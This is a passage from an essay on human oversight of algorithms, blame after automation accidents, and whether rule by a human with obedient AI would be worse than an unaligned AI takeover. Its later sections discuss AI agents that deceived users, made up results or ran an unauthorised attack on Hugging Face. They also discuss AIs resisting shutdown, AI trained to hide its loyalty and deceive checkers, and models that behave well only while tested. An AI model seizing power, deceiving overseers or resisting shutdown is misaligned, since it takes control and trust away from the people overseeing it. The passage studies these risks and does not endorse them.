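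Human oversight also gives people someone to appeal to. A woman who loses her benefit because a computer confused her with her sister can explain the mistake to a person. Green answers that she can do this only after the harm has begun, and that many people don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. If an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions, one person in ten appeals, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, 9,200 wrong decisions remain.

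An appeal could also help people who didn't make one, if the agency treated it as evidence of a wider fault. During Robodebt, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings in a higher court nor stopped the averaging. The tribunal didn't publish the rulings, so few outsiders knew about them.

Lawmakers could answer much of Green's criticism by making the duty of oversight testable. For example, they could define effective oversight under Article 14 as catching a certain share of planted errors in the time reviewers normally have. Green notes that none of the policies he studied requires anyone to test people and algorithm together before a government starts using the algorithm.

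Such a test is harder to design when officials are supposed to use discretion. An algorithm may correctly predict that a tenant will miss next month's rent, and a housing officer may still decide not to evict her because her child is in hospital. A test that counted every departure from a correct prediction as an error would penalise the officer for doing his job. Green also thinks that some uses of algorithms, including facial recognition by police, would be unjust even if reviewers caught every mistake, and that better reviewers would only make those uses easier to defend.

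### Institutional oversight

Green's own remedy is to make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. He calls this institutional oversight, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be banned. In the rest, the algorithm can do most of the deciding if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

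If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. For an office that wants to use a score to detect benefit fraud, the evidence might look like this:

| What the agency has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The score is accurate and fair | Error rates on past claims with known outcomes, for each group of claimants |
| Outsiders can examine it | The source code, the training data and an account of its development |
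| It improves people's decisions | Experiments with and without the score, first on laypeople and then on benefit staff |
| Staff can oversee it | The share of wrong scores they correct and of right scores they spoil |
| It keeps working | A plan to record overrides after launch and check them for racial disparities |

Such evidence could show that staff do better with the score than without it but worse than the score alone, as happened when people used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews. An agency that tested only staff using the score would not discover this. If the decision needs little discretion, Green's approach would then favour relying mainly on the score.

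In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

This would probably have made Robodebt harder to launch. A trial on a few hundred old cases could have shown that averaging created false debts. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method was unlawful. Officials would have found it harder to ignore that advice if they had needed to publish a justification and answer questions about it.

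Public approval also has limits. Voters may welcome a harsh system if it affects only an unpopular minority, and an agency may rely on flattering tests from the company selling the algorithm. Green's proposal covers only governments, so it wouldn't restrain a private insurer. Each new model also calls for a new test of its reviewers, so an agency that changes its model every three months would need either a new approval each time or a standing rule against installing updates until its staff pass again.

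## Who is blamed when an automated system fails?

Green objects to oversight policies partly because a human reviewer may take the blame for a system's failure even when the main fault lies elsewhere. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same pattern after accidents in a power station, an airliner and a self-driving car.

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing some of the force of a crash. In Elish's "moral crumple zone," the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because reporters look first at the person nearest the accident and official rules often say that this person was in charge. Elish writes mainly about how the American public assigns blame, and leaves legal liability to others.

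### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Managers had ignored problems with filters in the cooling system. While trying to clear a blockage, two workers accidentally cut off the flow of water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed the relief valve's position. The backup water supply also failed, because someone had left a different valve closed after a test two days earlier.

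The operators then made things worse. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that these mistakes helped cause the accident and made it worse, but she objects that many accounts stopped there. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". "Human error" could include the managers who ignored the filters and the designers who left out a gauge, but Elish finds that people generally use it to mean the operators.

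### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually without the automatic protection against stalling. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and these pilots had enough height and time to do it, but they failed to, and all 228 people on board died.

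The pilots' failure to recover was a serious error, but the plane's design made it more likely. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so at one point the first pushed forward while the second pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, as if he had done something wrong.

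News reports on the 2009 Rio-Paris crash concentrated on the pilots, and in 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and the plane's maker, Airbus. It found that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus had known of 20 cases of sensors icing up at high altitude, but had underestimated the danger and failed to inform airlines properly. Air France hadn't trained its pilots for the situation. The presiding judge said the crew had done everything they could and deserved no blame, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*.

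The ruling goes further than Elish, who never claims that the pilots were blameless. It also shows that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent. But the ruling took 17 years, and both companies are challenging it in France's highest court. Each company was fined 225,000 euros, the legal maximum, which is less than 1,000 euros for each person who died.

### The safety driver and the company

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). When the software detected her, the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 45 miles an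 hour, a speed from which hard braking can stop a car in about 30 metres.

Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber's own system was designed not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver to brake instead. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

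The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green (not the Green who criticizes oversight policies) finds this ranking inexplicable. The car had already completed the test route 72 times, and he thinks any driver would have stopped paying close attention.

Uber had been cleared of criminal liability by 2019, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). She is the only person with a criminal conviction in the case, although she had no say in how the car braked. Uber did face some consequences, since it settled with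 Herzberg's family and later sold its self-driving division.

### Two-thirds and one-third

A Florida jury divided the blame differently in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant attention. While he was looking for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly hurt her boyfriend. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

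The jurors valued the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, about $42.6 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed nearly twice the value of the losses, even though the jury thought McGee was mostly to blame.

Tesla is appealing the verdict, and in November 2026 it again argued that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association says that carmakers shouldn't have to pay for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the car was defective and that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M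 Crash Verdict*). If the victims' side is right, Tesla helped cause the inattention it blames on McGee.

### How people divide blame

Cases that reach the news may not be typical, so *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested the pattern with invented crashes. In one study, 779 Americans read about a car that stays on course and kills a pedestrian when it should have swerved. For some, the car had one driver, human or machine. For others, it had a main driver and a standby driver, and neither acted. Participants rated each side from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the table combines the two ratings.

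| Who was driving | Car or its maker | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 36.3 | 75.7 |
| Human, with machine on standby | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| Machine, with human on standby | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Machine alone | 75.6 | 32.6 |

Putting a human on standby cut the maker's rating by 16 points, even though the machine made the same mistake. Putting a second machine on standby didn't have the same effect. In another of the studies, a machine driving with a machine partner was rated about 68, compared with 57 when its partner was human.

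This supports Elish, but other results complicate her argument. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver much more than the other, whether the one at fault was human or machine. A passenger who had no part in the driving got some blame (32.6), but so did the maker of a car that a human drove alone (36.3). In a third study, about whether to hit one pedestrian or five, people and machines got similar ratings.

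The experiments also leave out how little control the human had, the feature that matters most to Elish. Researchers could repeat them with a standby driver who has ten seconds, three seconds or half a second to react. If blame fell steeply as the time got shorter, people would be better judges than Elish fears, but if it barely fell, her case would be much stronger.

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be lenient with carmakers when the human and the automated system both make mistakes. The Florida jury assigned most of the responsibility to the human driver, but its punitive award was not lenient. One verdict can't settle whether the prediction was right, especially since it may be overturned on appeal.

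### Who pays for the repair

Misplaced blame is unfair to operators and can leave everyone else less safe. Suppose a fault in a lorry's driving software causes £10 million of harm a year, and the maker could prevent it for £4 million a year. If the maker pays for all the harm, the repair saves it £6 million a year. If the supervising drivers are liable for two-thirds, the maker's share is only about £3.3 million, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. The drivers would gain from the repair but can't make it themselves.

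This suggests how a nominal human reviewer could be worse than none. Suppose an unsupervised system has 100 accidents in its first year, and its maker, who pays for them all, halves the number every year. A reviewer who stops 40 per cent of accidents would reduce the first year's total to 60. But if the reviewer also takes most of the blame, the maker may cut the number by only a tenth each year. In the second year the supervised system has 54 accidents and the unsupervised one has 50. After four years the supervised system has had a total of about 206 accidents, and the unsupervised one about 188.

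Blame can also distort the design of machines that stand by to take over from a human. In the study of 779 people, such a machine received a blame score of 78.2 when it wrongly took over and killed someone, but only 48.5 when it failed to step in. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) warns that manufacturers may therefore make these systems too passive.

Punitive damages can restore a company's incentive to fix defects. The damages against Tesla in Florida were so large that if victims won similar awards in just over half of comparable crashes, the company would on average pay for all the harm. Without punitive damages, it would pay for a third at most. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses, according to Electrek's *Florida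 AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million, which is still more than the full losses.

However, companies have other reasons to fix faults. Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available again after Herzberg's death, though no criminal conviction forced it to. Airbus had started replacing the faulty sensors before the Air France crash, though not on that plane. American rules make the pilot directly responsible for a flight, yet Elish agrees that automation has made flying much safer. One likely reason is that air accident investigators look for every cause, and regulators can order repairs whoever is to blame. Neglected repairs are therefore a greater danger where nobody has these powers, which is still true of most AI assistants.

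Employers also usually have to compensate people their staff carelessly injure, so a company can't avoid paying just by blaming an employee. Someone who uses an AI tool on their own behalf has no employer to pay for them.

### Matching liability to control

Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold people responsible, since a machine can't answer to society for what it does. Holding a person responsible can also make a system safer. An engineer who can refuse to approve a bridge, and who may lose her licence if it falls, has a good reason to check the drawings. But if she has only 15 seconds for each drawing, she can't check them properly, and the threat of losing her licence will just make her want a different job.

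Liability rules can account for this. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A company is responsible for the driving instead. The car can signal the person to take over, but the person must have time to do so before responsibility passes back. Such a rule would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot leaves the driver in charge.

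The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect can claim from the maker without proving carelessness. The maker's liability to the victim isn't reduced when someone else, such as an inattentive driver, also contributed to the harm. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the driver. This protects victims and gives the maker a reason to fix defects, without excusing reckless users.

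A court could hold the company liable for an AI adviser's error unless the company showed that ordinary reviewers catch errors of that kind in the time they have. A hospital's tests with planted errors would provide the evidence. The company would then have a reason to pay for reviewers who catch mistakes rather than reviewers who only sign off. This rule would work less well for open-weight models, because their makers can't control how people use them.

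Existing cases show how much having a person between the system and the outcome can change who pays. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The New York lawyers who filed court decisions invented by ChatGPT paid the fine themselves, and OpenAI paid nothing. That was fair because the lawyers could easily have checked the decisions, but it would be less fair to a user who had no practical way to check.

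The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the same question about AI agents. Nobody approved the attack, so there was no operator to blame. The nearest equivalents were the on-call staff who had looked into an earlier run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Unlike Vasquez, they had time to think, so some criticism may be fair. But punishing only them would give OpenAI little reason to change how it isolates its agents or to keep its safeguards on during tests.

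## Would a human with superintelligence be better than an unaligned AI?

Courts can fine a carmaker or an AI company, but they could do nothing to a superintelligent human who had taken over the world. Many defenders of augmentation would still prefer that human to an unaligned AI, because they expect even a tyrant to share some values with other people, whereas an unaligned AI might share none.

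Suppose a takeover has already happened and will last. In one case, a person rules with a superintelligent AI that does whatever he wants. In the other, the AI itself rules and pursues goals its makers never intended. Which outcome is worse is a separate question from which is more likely.

The answer affects the ledger of invented risks, in which autonomous AI and augmentation tied at 20 when all disasters counted as equally bad. Seizure of power by an operator accounts for 4 of the 20 for autonomous AI and 7 of the 20 for augmentation. If a seizure is half as bad as the other disasters, the totals become 18 and 16.5, and augmentation looks safer. If it is twice as bad, they become 24 and 27, and autonomous AI looks safer.

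### A bad sample of humanity

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by an AI would be less bad than rule by a human. Davidson co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, but the takeover piece is a rough research note, and Forethought is less confident in the note's conclusions.

Davidson's argument starts with what people and AIs learn from. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. A shop assistant who takes money from the till can keep it if nobody notices. AI companies mostly reward their models for being kind and helpful, and can watch a model far more closely than a manager can watch staff. Davidson thought the AIs of early 2025 were much more patient, honest and selfless than people, as one would expect from such training.

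People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and callous, and some may be vengeful or enjoy cruelty. He thinks an AI is less likely to have these motives, because developers will try not to reward them.

He also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over the world would probably avoid enormous blunders, such as making a threat that ends in ruin for both sides. A human ruler could do just as well by following his AI's advice, but he might not take it.

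Davidson argues in the human's favour that much cruelty serves a purpose, so someone who already has everything has less reason to hurt people. Leopold II's agents in the Congo, for example, killed and mutilated people to get rubber, which a ruler with robots could produce without forced labour. This argument applies less to a ruler who enjoys hurting people.

### Kinder on average but worse as a ruler

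Davidson recognises that comparing typical AIs with typical people is a problem, because the typical ones may not seize power. Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose we score how good each human's and each AI's values are, and human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, because training has made AIs kinder, but their standard deviation is 3, because we know much less about what values AIs will have. Any human or AI that scores below −1 would seize power if they could.

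For a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average score of those below a cut-off *c* is *m* − *s* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *m*)/*s*. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*. For humans, *z* is −1 and the result is −0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AIs, *z* is −0.67 and the result is 1 − 3 × 0.319/0.252, or about −2.8. Although the average AI is better than the average human, the AIs that seize power are worse on average than the humans who do.

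| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |
| Less kind AIs | 0 | 3 | 37% | −3.1 |
| More predictable AIs | 1 | 1.5 | 9% | −1.7 |

The AIs' average kindness makes surprisingly little difference to how bad an AI ruler would be. If it fell by one point, more AIs would seize power, but the average AI ruler would be only 0.3 points worse. Predictability matters more, since halving the standard deviation of the AIs' kindness would make the average AI ruler almost as good as the average human ruler.

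But Davidson argues that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human control and respects the law, and only partly on whether its goals are good. An AI that wants to cure every disease might take over to cure them faster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly notes that the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as well to an AI with perfect long-term values. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept control, but weaker evidence that they had given it bad values.

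To include this in the calculation, suppose that the 25 per cent of AIs and 16 per cent of humans who are least willing to accept control seize power. The average AI ruler then scores about 1 − 3.8*r* and the average human ruler about −1.5*r*, where *r* is the correlation between refusing control and having bad values.

| Correlation (*r*) | Average AI ruler | Average human ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
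| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If the correlation is the same for humans and AIs, AI rulers are better on average only when it is below about 0.44. Davidson would probably expect a higher correlation for humans, since people who will do anything for power are often callous in other ways. If human rulers stay at −1.5, AI rulers are better whenever the correlation for AIs is below about two-thirds.

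There is some evidence that bad traits go together in AIs. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also began giving malicious advice and claiming that AIs should enslave humans, though it hadn't been trained to do either. This suggests that the correlation could be well above zero. But hiding a security flaw already harms the user, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the values of an AI that merely refuses to be switched off.

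### Goals with nothing human in them

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about what an AI would want. Their book treats losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores, as Carlsmith explains in an essay responding to the book. They think at least one of these drives would probably have no limit, so the AI would always want more matter and energy to satisfy it.

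A human dictator may be vain and greedy, but he probably also likes music, jokes and good food, and may love his daughter. A world arranged to suit him would still contain some things that other people value. Even without hating people, an AI that had learned to care only about passing tests might fill the world with machines that set and pass tests, leaving nobody to enjoy anything.

Davidson doubts that an AI's goals would be so alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both learn, and that developers will mostly succeed in teaching AIs to care about good things. He accepts that an AI's values might change as it learned more about the world, but points out that human values change for the same reason. For example, a thousand years ago many people might have said that only God was good.

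A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replies that AIs trained by trial and reward often learn goals very different from those their trainers wanted. One example is an image program that was meant to find tumours but learned to find rulers. The commenter expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but admits that this is only an intuition. A goal can also be easy to understand and still be worthless, as covering the Earth with rulers would be.

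Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented on an early draft, said in the discussion that he and others had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better. After reading Davidson's arguments, he still held that view, though with significant uncertainty. So he and Davidson disagree more about how much each consideration counts than about which ones matter.

In another exchange, one commenter said that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, while an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. Another replied that humans have always needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, but he needed allies, and he might have killed nearly everyone if he could have replaced those allies with AIs. The first commenter answered that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, and that imitations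 probably wouldn't satisfy them. The second expected AIs to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive company than humans.

Nobody can settle this by looking at history, for the reason the second commenter gave. But as the first also argued, people who survive under a tyrant may one day have a better life, whereas extinction is final. That possibility is a strong reason to prefer a human ruler to an unaligned AI if the ruler will eventually die, but a weaker reason if his AI can keep him alive and in power indefinitely.

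Much also depends on how hard alignment is. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this among three questions they leave unsettled. The other two, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists, mainly concern how likely a takeover is. The difficulty of alignment also affects how bad a takeover would be. The commenter evhub thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because in the hard case the failures that lead an AI to take over would also leave it with worse values.

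People deciding whether to work on alignment face a narrower choice, because their work makes the most difference when it turns a near miss into a success. As another commenter observes, an AI that its makers almost aligned is more likely than most unaligned AIs to have kept some human values. If success means an AI that obeys one dictator, the work could therefore improve the outcome only slightly, or even make it worse.

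### Strange servants and strange rulers

How human an AI's motives need to be depends on whether it serves people or rules them. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. He also thinks current training methods would probably fail to get such goals exactly right. This concedes a lot to Yudkowsky and Soares about what an AI would do once it ruled.

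He disagrees about whether an AI with strange motives would take over. He compares it to an image-recognition program, which can mistake a slightly altered picture of a cat for something else, as no human would, and still be reliable enough for everyday use. Similarly, an AI could follow instructions for odd reasons, and its owner would be safe as long as it refused every chance to seize power that it actually got.

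Carlsmith thinks whether an AI tries to seize power depends on four things: how satisfied it would be otherwise, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligence could take over so easily that even a little ambition would be enough to make it try. He expects the less powerful AIs that come first to face real obstacles. They might want more computers and still reject a plan to steal them, because they are unwilling to deceive anyone or are likely to get caught.

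An AI that refuses to lie might still find a way to take over without lying, and Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange AIs that are smarter than humans to turn down power. His argument gives some reason to expect fewer AI takeovers, but little reason to expect a better world after one. The argument also applies fairly well to augmentation, because a person can work with an assistant whose motives are odd without wanting it to be in charge.

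### Rulers who enjoy suffering

Suffering on a far greater scale than any so far may be worse than an empty universe. The possibility of such suffering is called a suffering risk, and one possible source is a cruel human with obedient AI. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people with very high levels of at least some of these traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism.

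They give examples of leaders whose cruelty went beyond what they needed to stay in power. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing victims and had their loved ones watch. After the failed plot to kill him in 1944, Hitler ordered the conspirators hanged, and the hangings were filmed. Albert Speer later said that Hitler watched the film again and again. Davidson's point that a secure ruler has less reason for cruelty provides little reassurance about leaders like these.

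Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AGI and a way to live forever as a computer simulation. Nobody would be left to restrain him. Alignment would make this outcome worse, because the AI would carry out his wishes faithfully.

However, they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to the broader causes of catastrophe fairly weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability or extreme ideologies may also explain atrocities better than personality does. Some people who held power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, used it relatively well.

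Even a small chance of a sadistic ruler could decide whether human or AI rule is better. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, an empty universe is worth 0, and a world run by a sadist is worth −1,000. Suppose also that a human ruler has a 70 per cent chance of creating a fairly good future worth 40, a 1 per cent chance of being a sadist, and otherwise creates a future worth 0. An AI has a 15 per cent chance of creating the fairly good future and otherwise creates one worth 0. On average, human rule is worth 18 and AI rule is worth 6.

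If the chance of a sadist rises from 1 to 3 per cent, human rule is worth −2 and the AI becomes the better choice. The two options are equal at 2.2 per cent. Someone who thinks a sadist's world would be ten times worse, at −10,000, should prefer the AI once the chance of a sadist exceeds 0.22 per cent, but nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

The example may understate how much harm the AI could do, since an AI could also cause great suffering without enjoying it. It might run experiments on simulated minds or threaten a rival. Althaus and Baumann worry that AIs could inherit a malevolent person's willingness to carry out threats. A would-be dictator who trains an AI to hide its loyalty to him is also training it to deceive the people who check it. If the AI then turns on him, the world will be ruled by an AI that was trained to deceive.

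Augmentation programs should keep the most malevolent people away from the most powerful tools. This is difficult because clever malevolent people can lie in interviews and on questionnaires, so Althaus and Baumann want tests that are hard to cheat. They also suggest that selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies may be especially important if parents ever use genetic methods to have highly intelligent children, but they urge extreme caution about unintended harm.

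### Are AIs still kinder than people?

Davidson formed his opinion of AI's character from models that mostly answered questions. In 2026 AI agents did much more on their own, and they sometimes deceived their users, made up results or, as in the attack on Hugging Face, did things nobody had authorised. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AIs are more honest and cooperative than people.

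Davidson had anticipated part of the problem, warning that future AIs would do far more of their training on automated tasks, such as programming and AI research, where a computer rewards them for success instead of kindness. They might learn to want constant progress or to hate running out of time. He thought such AIs might waste much of the future on things that people don't value, though he didn't expect them to be cruel.

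Carlsmith found that AIs had mostly deceived people or resisted shutdown for reasons that humans could understand, such as finishing a task. He hadn't seen a convincing case of an AI rebelling in pursuit of a truly alien long-term goal. The later attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test. This is slightly reassuring, but an AI can do harm for understandable reasons, just as a burglar can.

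He also complains that people treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This is a fair warning about 2026, when failures made the news and millions of uneventful tasks did not. But a chatbot's good behaviour may tell us little about how it would behave if it had something to gain. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter predicted that AI agents with human-like opportunities and incentives would behave much as humans do.

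How much these incidents should affect the comparison depends on Davidson's correction. Suppose they lower the AIs' average score from 1 to 0. If only AIs with bad values seize power, the average AI ruler's score falls slightly, from −2.8 to −3.1. If refusing control has nothing to do with values, it falls from 1 to 0, and the average AI ruler loses its whole advantage over the average human ruler.

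Davidson suggests training that might prevent some of this. A programming AI could practise in a simulated company, where trainers would sometimes grade how it treated colleagues and customers as well as whether its program worked.

### Beliefs that decide the answer

People who disagree about which ruler would be worse usually disagree about one or more of these beliefs:

| Belief | Ruler it favours | What should weaken it |
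|---|---|---|
| An AI's goals would include things that people value | AI | AIs that use unchecked power in simulations for ends nobody wants |
| AIs that refuse control may still have good values | AI | Experiments in which training AIs to resist shutdown also makes them cruel or dishonest |
| Secure rulers have little reason to be cruel | Human | Evidence that dictators become no gentler once their rivals are gone |
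| Few people who could seize power are sadists | Human | Reliable tests that find sadism common among people close to controlling powerful AI |
| Extreme suffering isn't much worse than extinction | Human | Moral arguments, since no experiment could settle it |

The evidence on dictators casts some doubt on the third belief, although none of those dictators was as secure as a ruler with obedient machines might be.

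Researchers could test the beliefs about AI more directly. They could train some copies of a model mainly on automated tasks and others mainly on treating people well. Within each group, they would train half the copies to accept shutdown and half to resist it. Each copy would run a simulated country for 50 years, with no elections and nobody able to overrule it. Judges who didn't know how each copy had been trained would decide whether they would want to live in its country.

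If the copies that resisted shutdown governed as well as the others, Davidson's correction would look sound. If they governed much worse, a takeover would be a sign of bad values as well as failed control. If the copies trained on automated tasks neglected their citizens to improve a statistic such as factory output, Yudkowsky and Soares's fears would look more reasonable.

The main difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well until it has real power. Researchers could look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test, and compare its decisions when those signs are strong with its decisions when they are weak. Human volunteers could run the same country for comparison, but they would know it was a game, and few sadists would volunteer for a test that might expose them.
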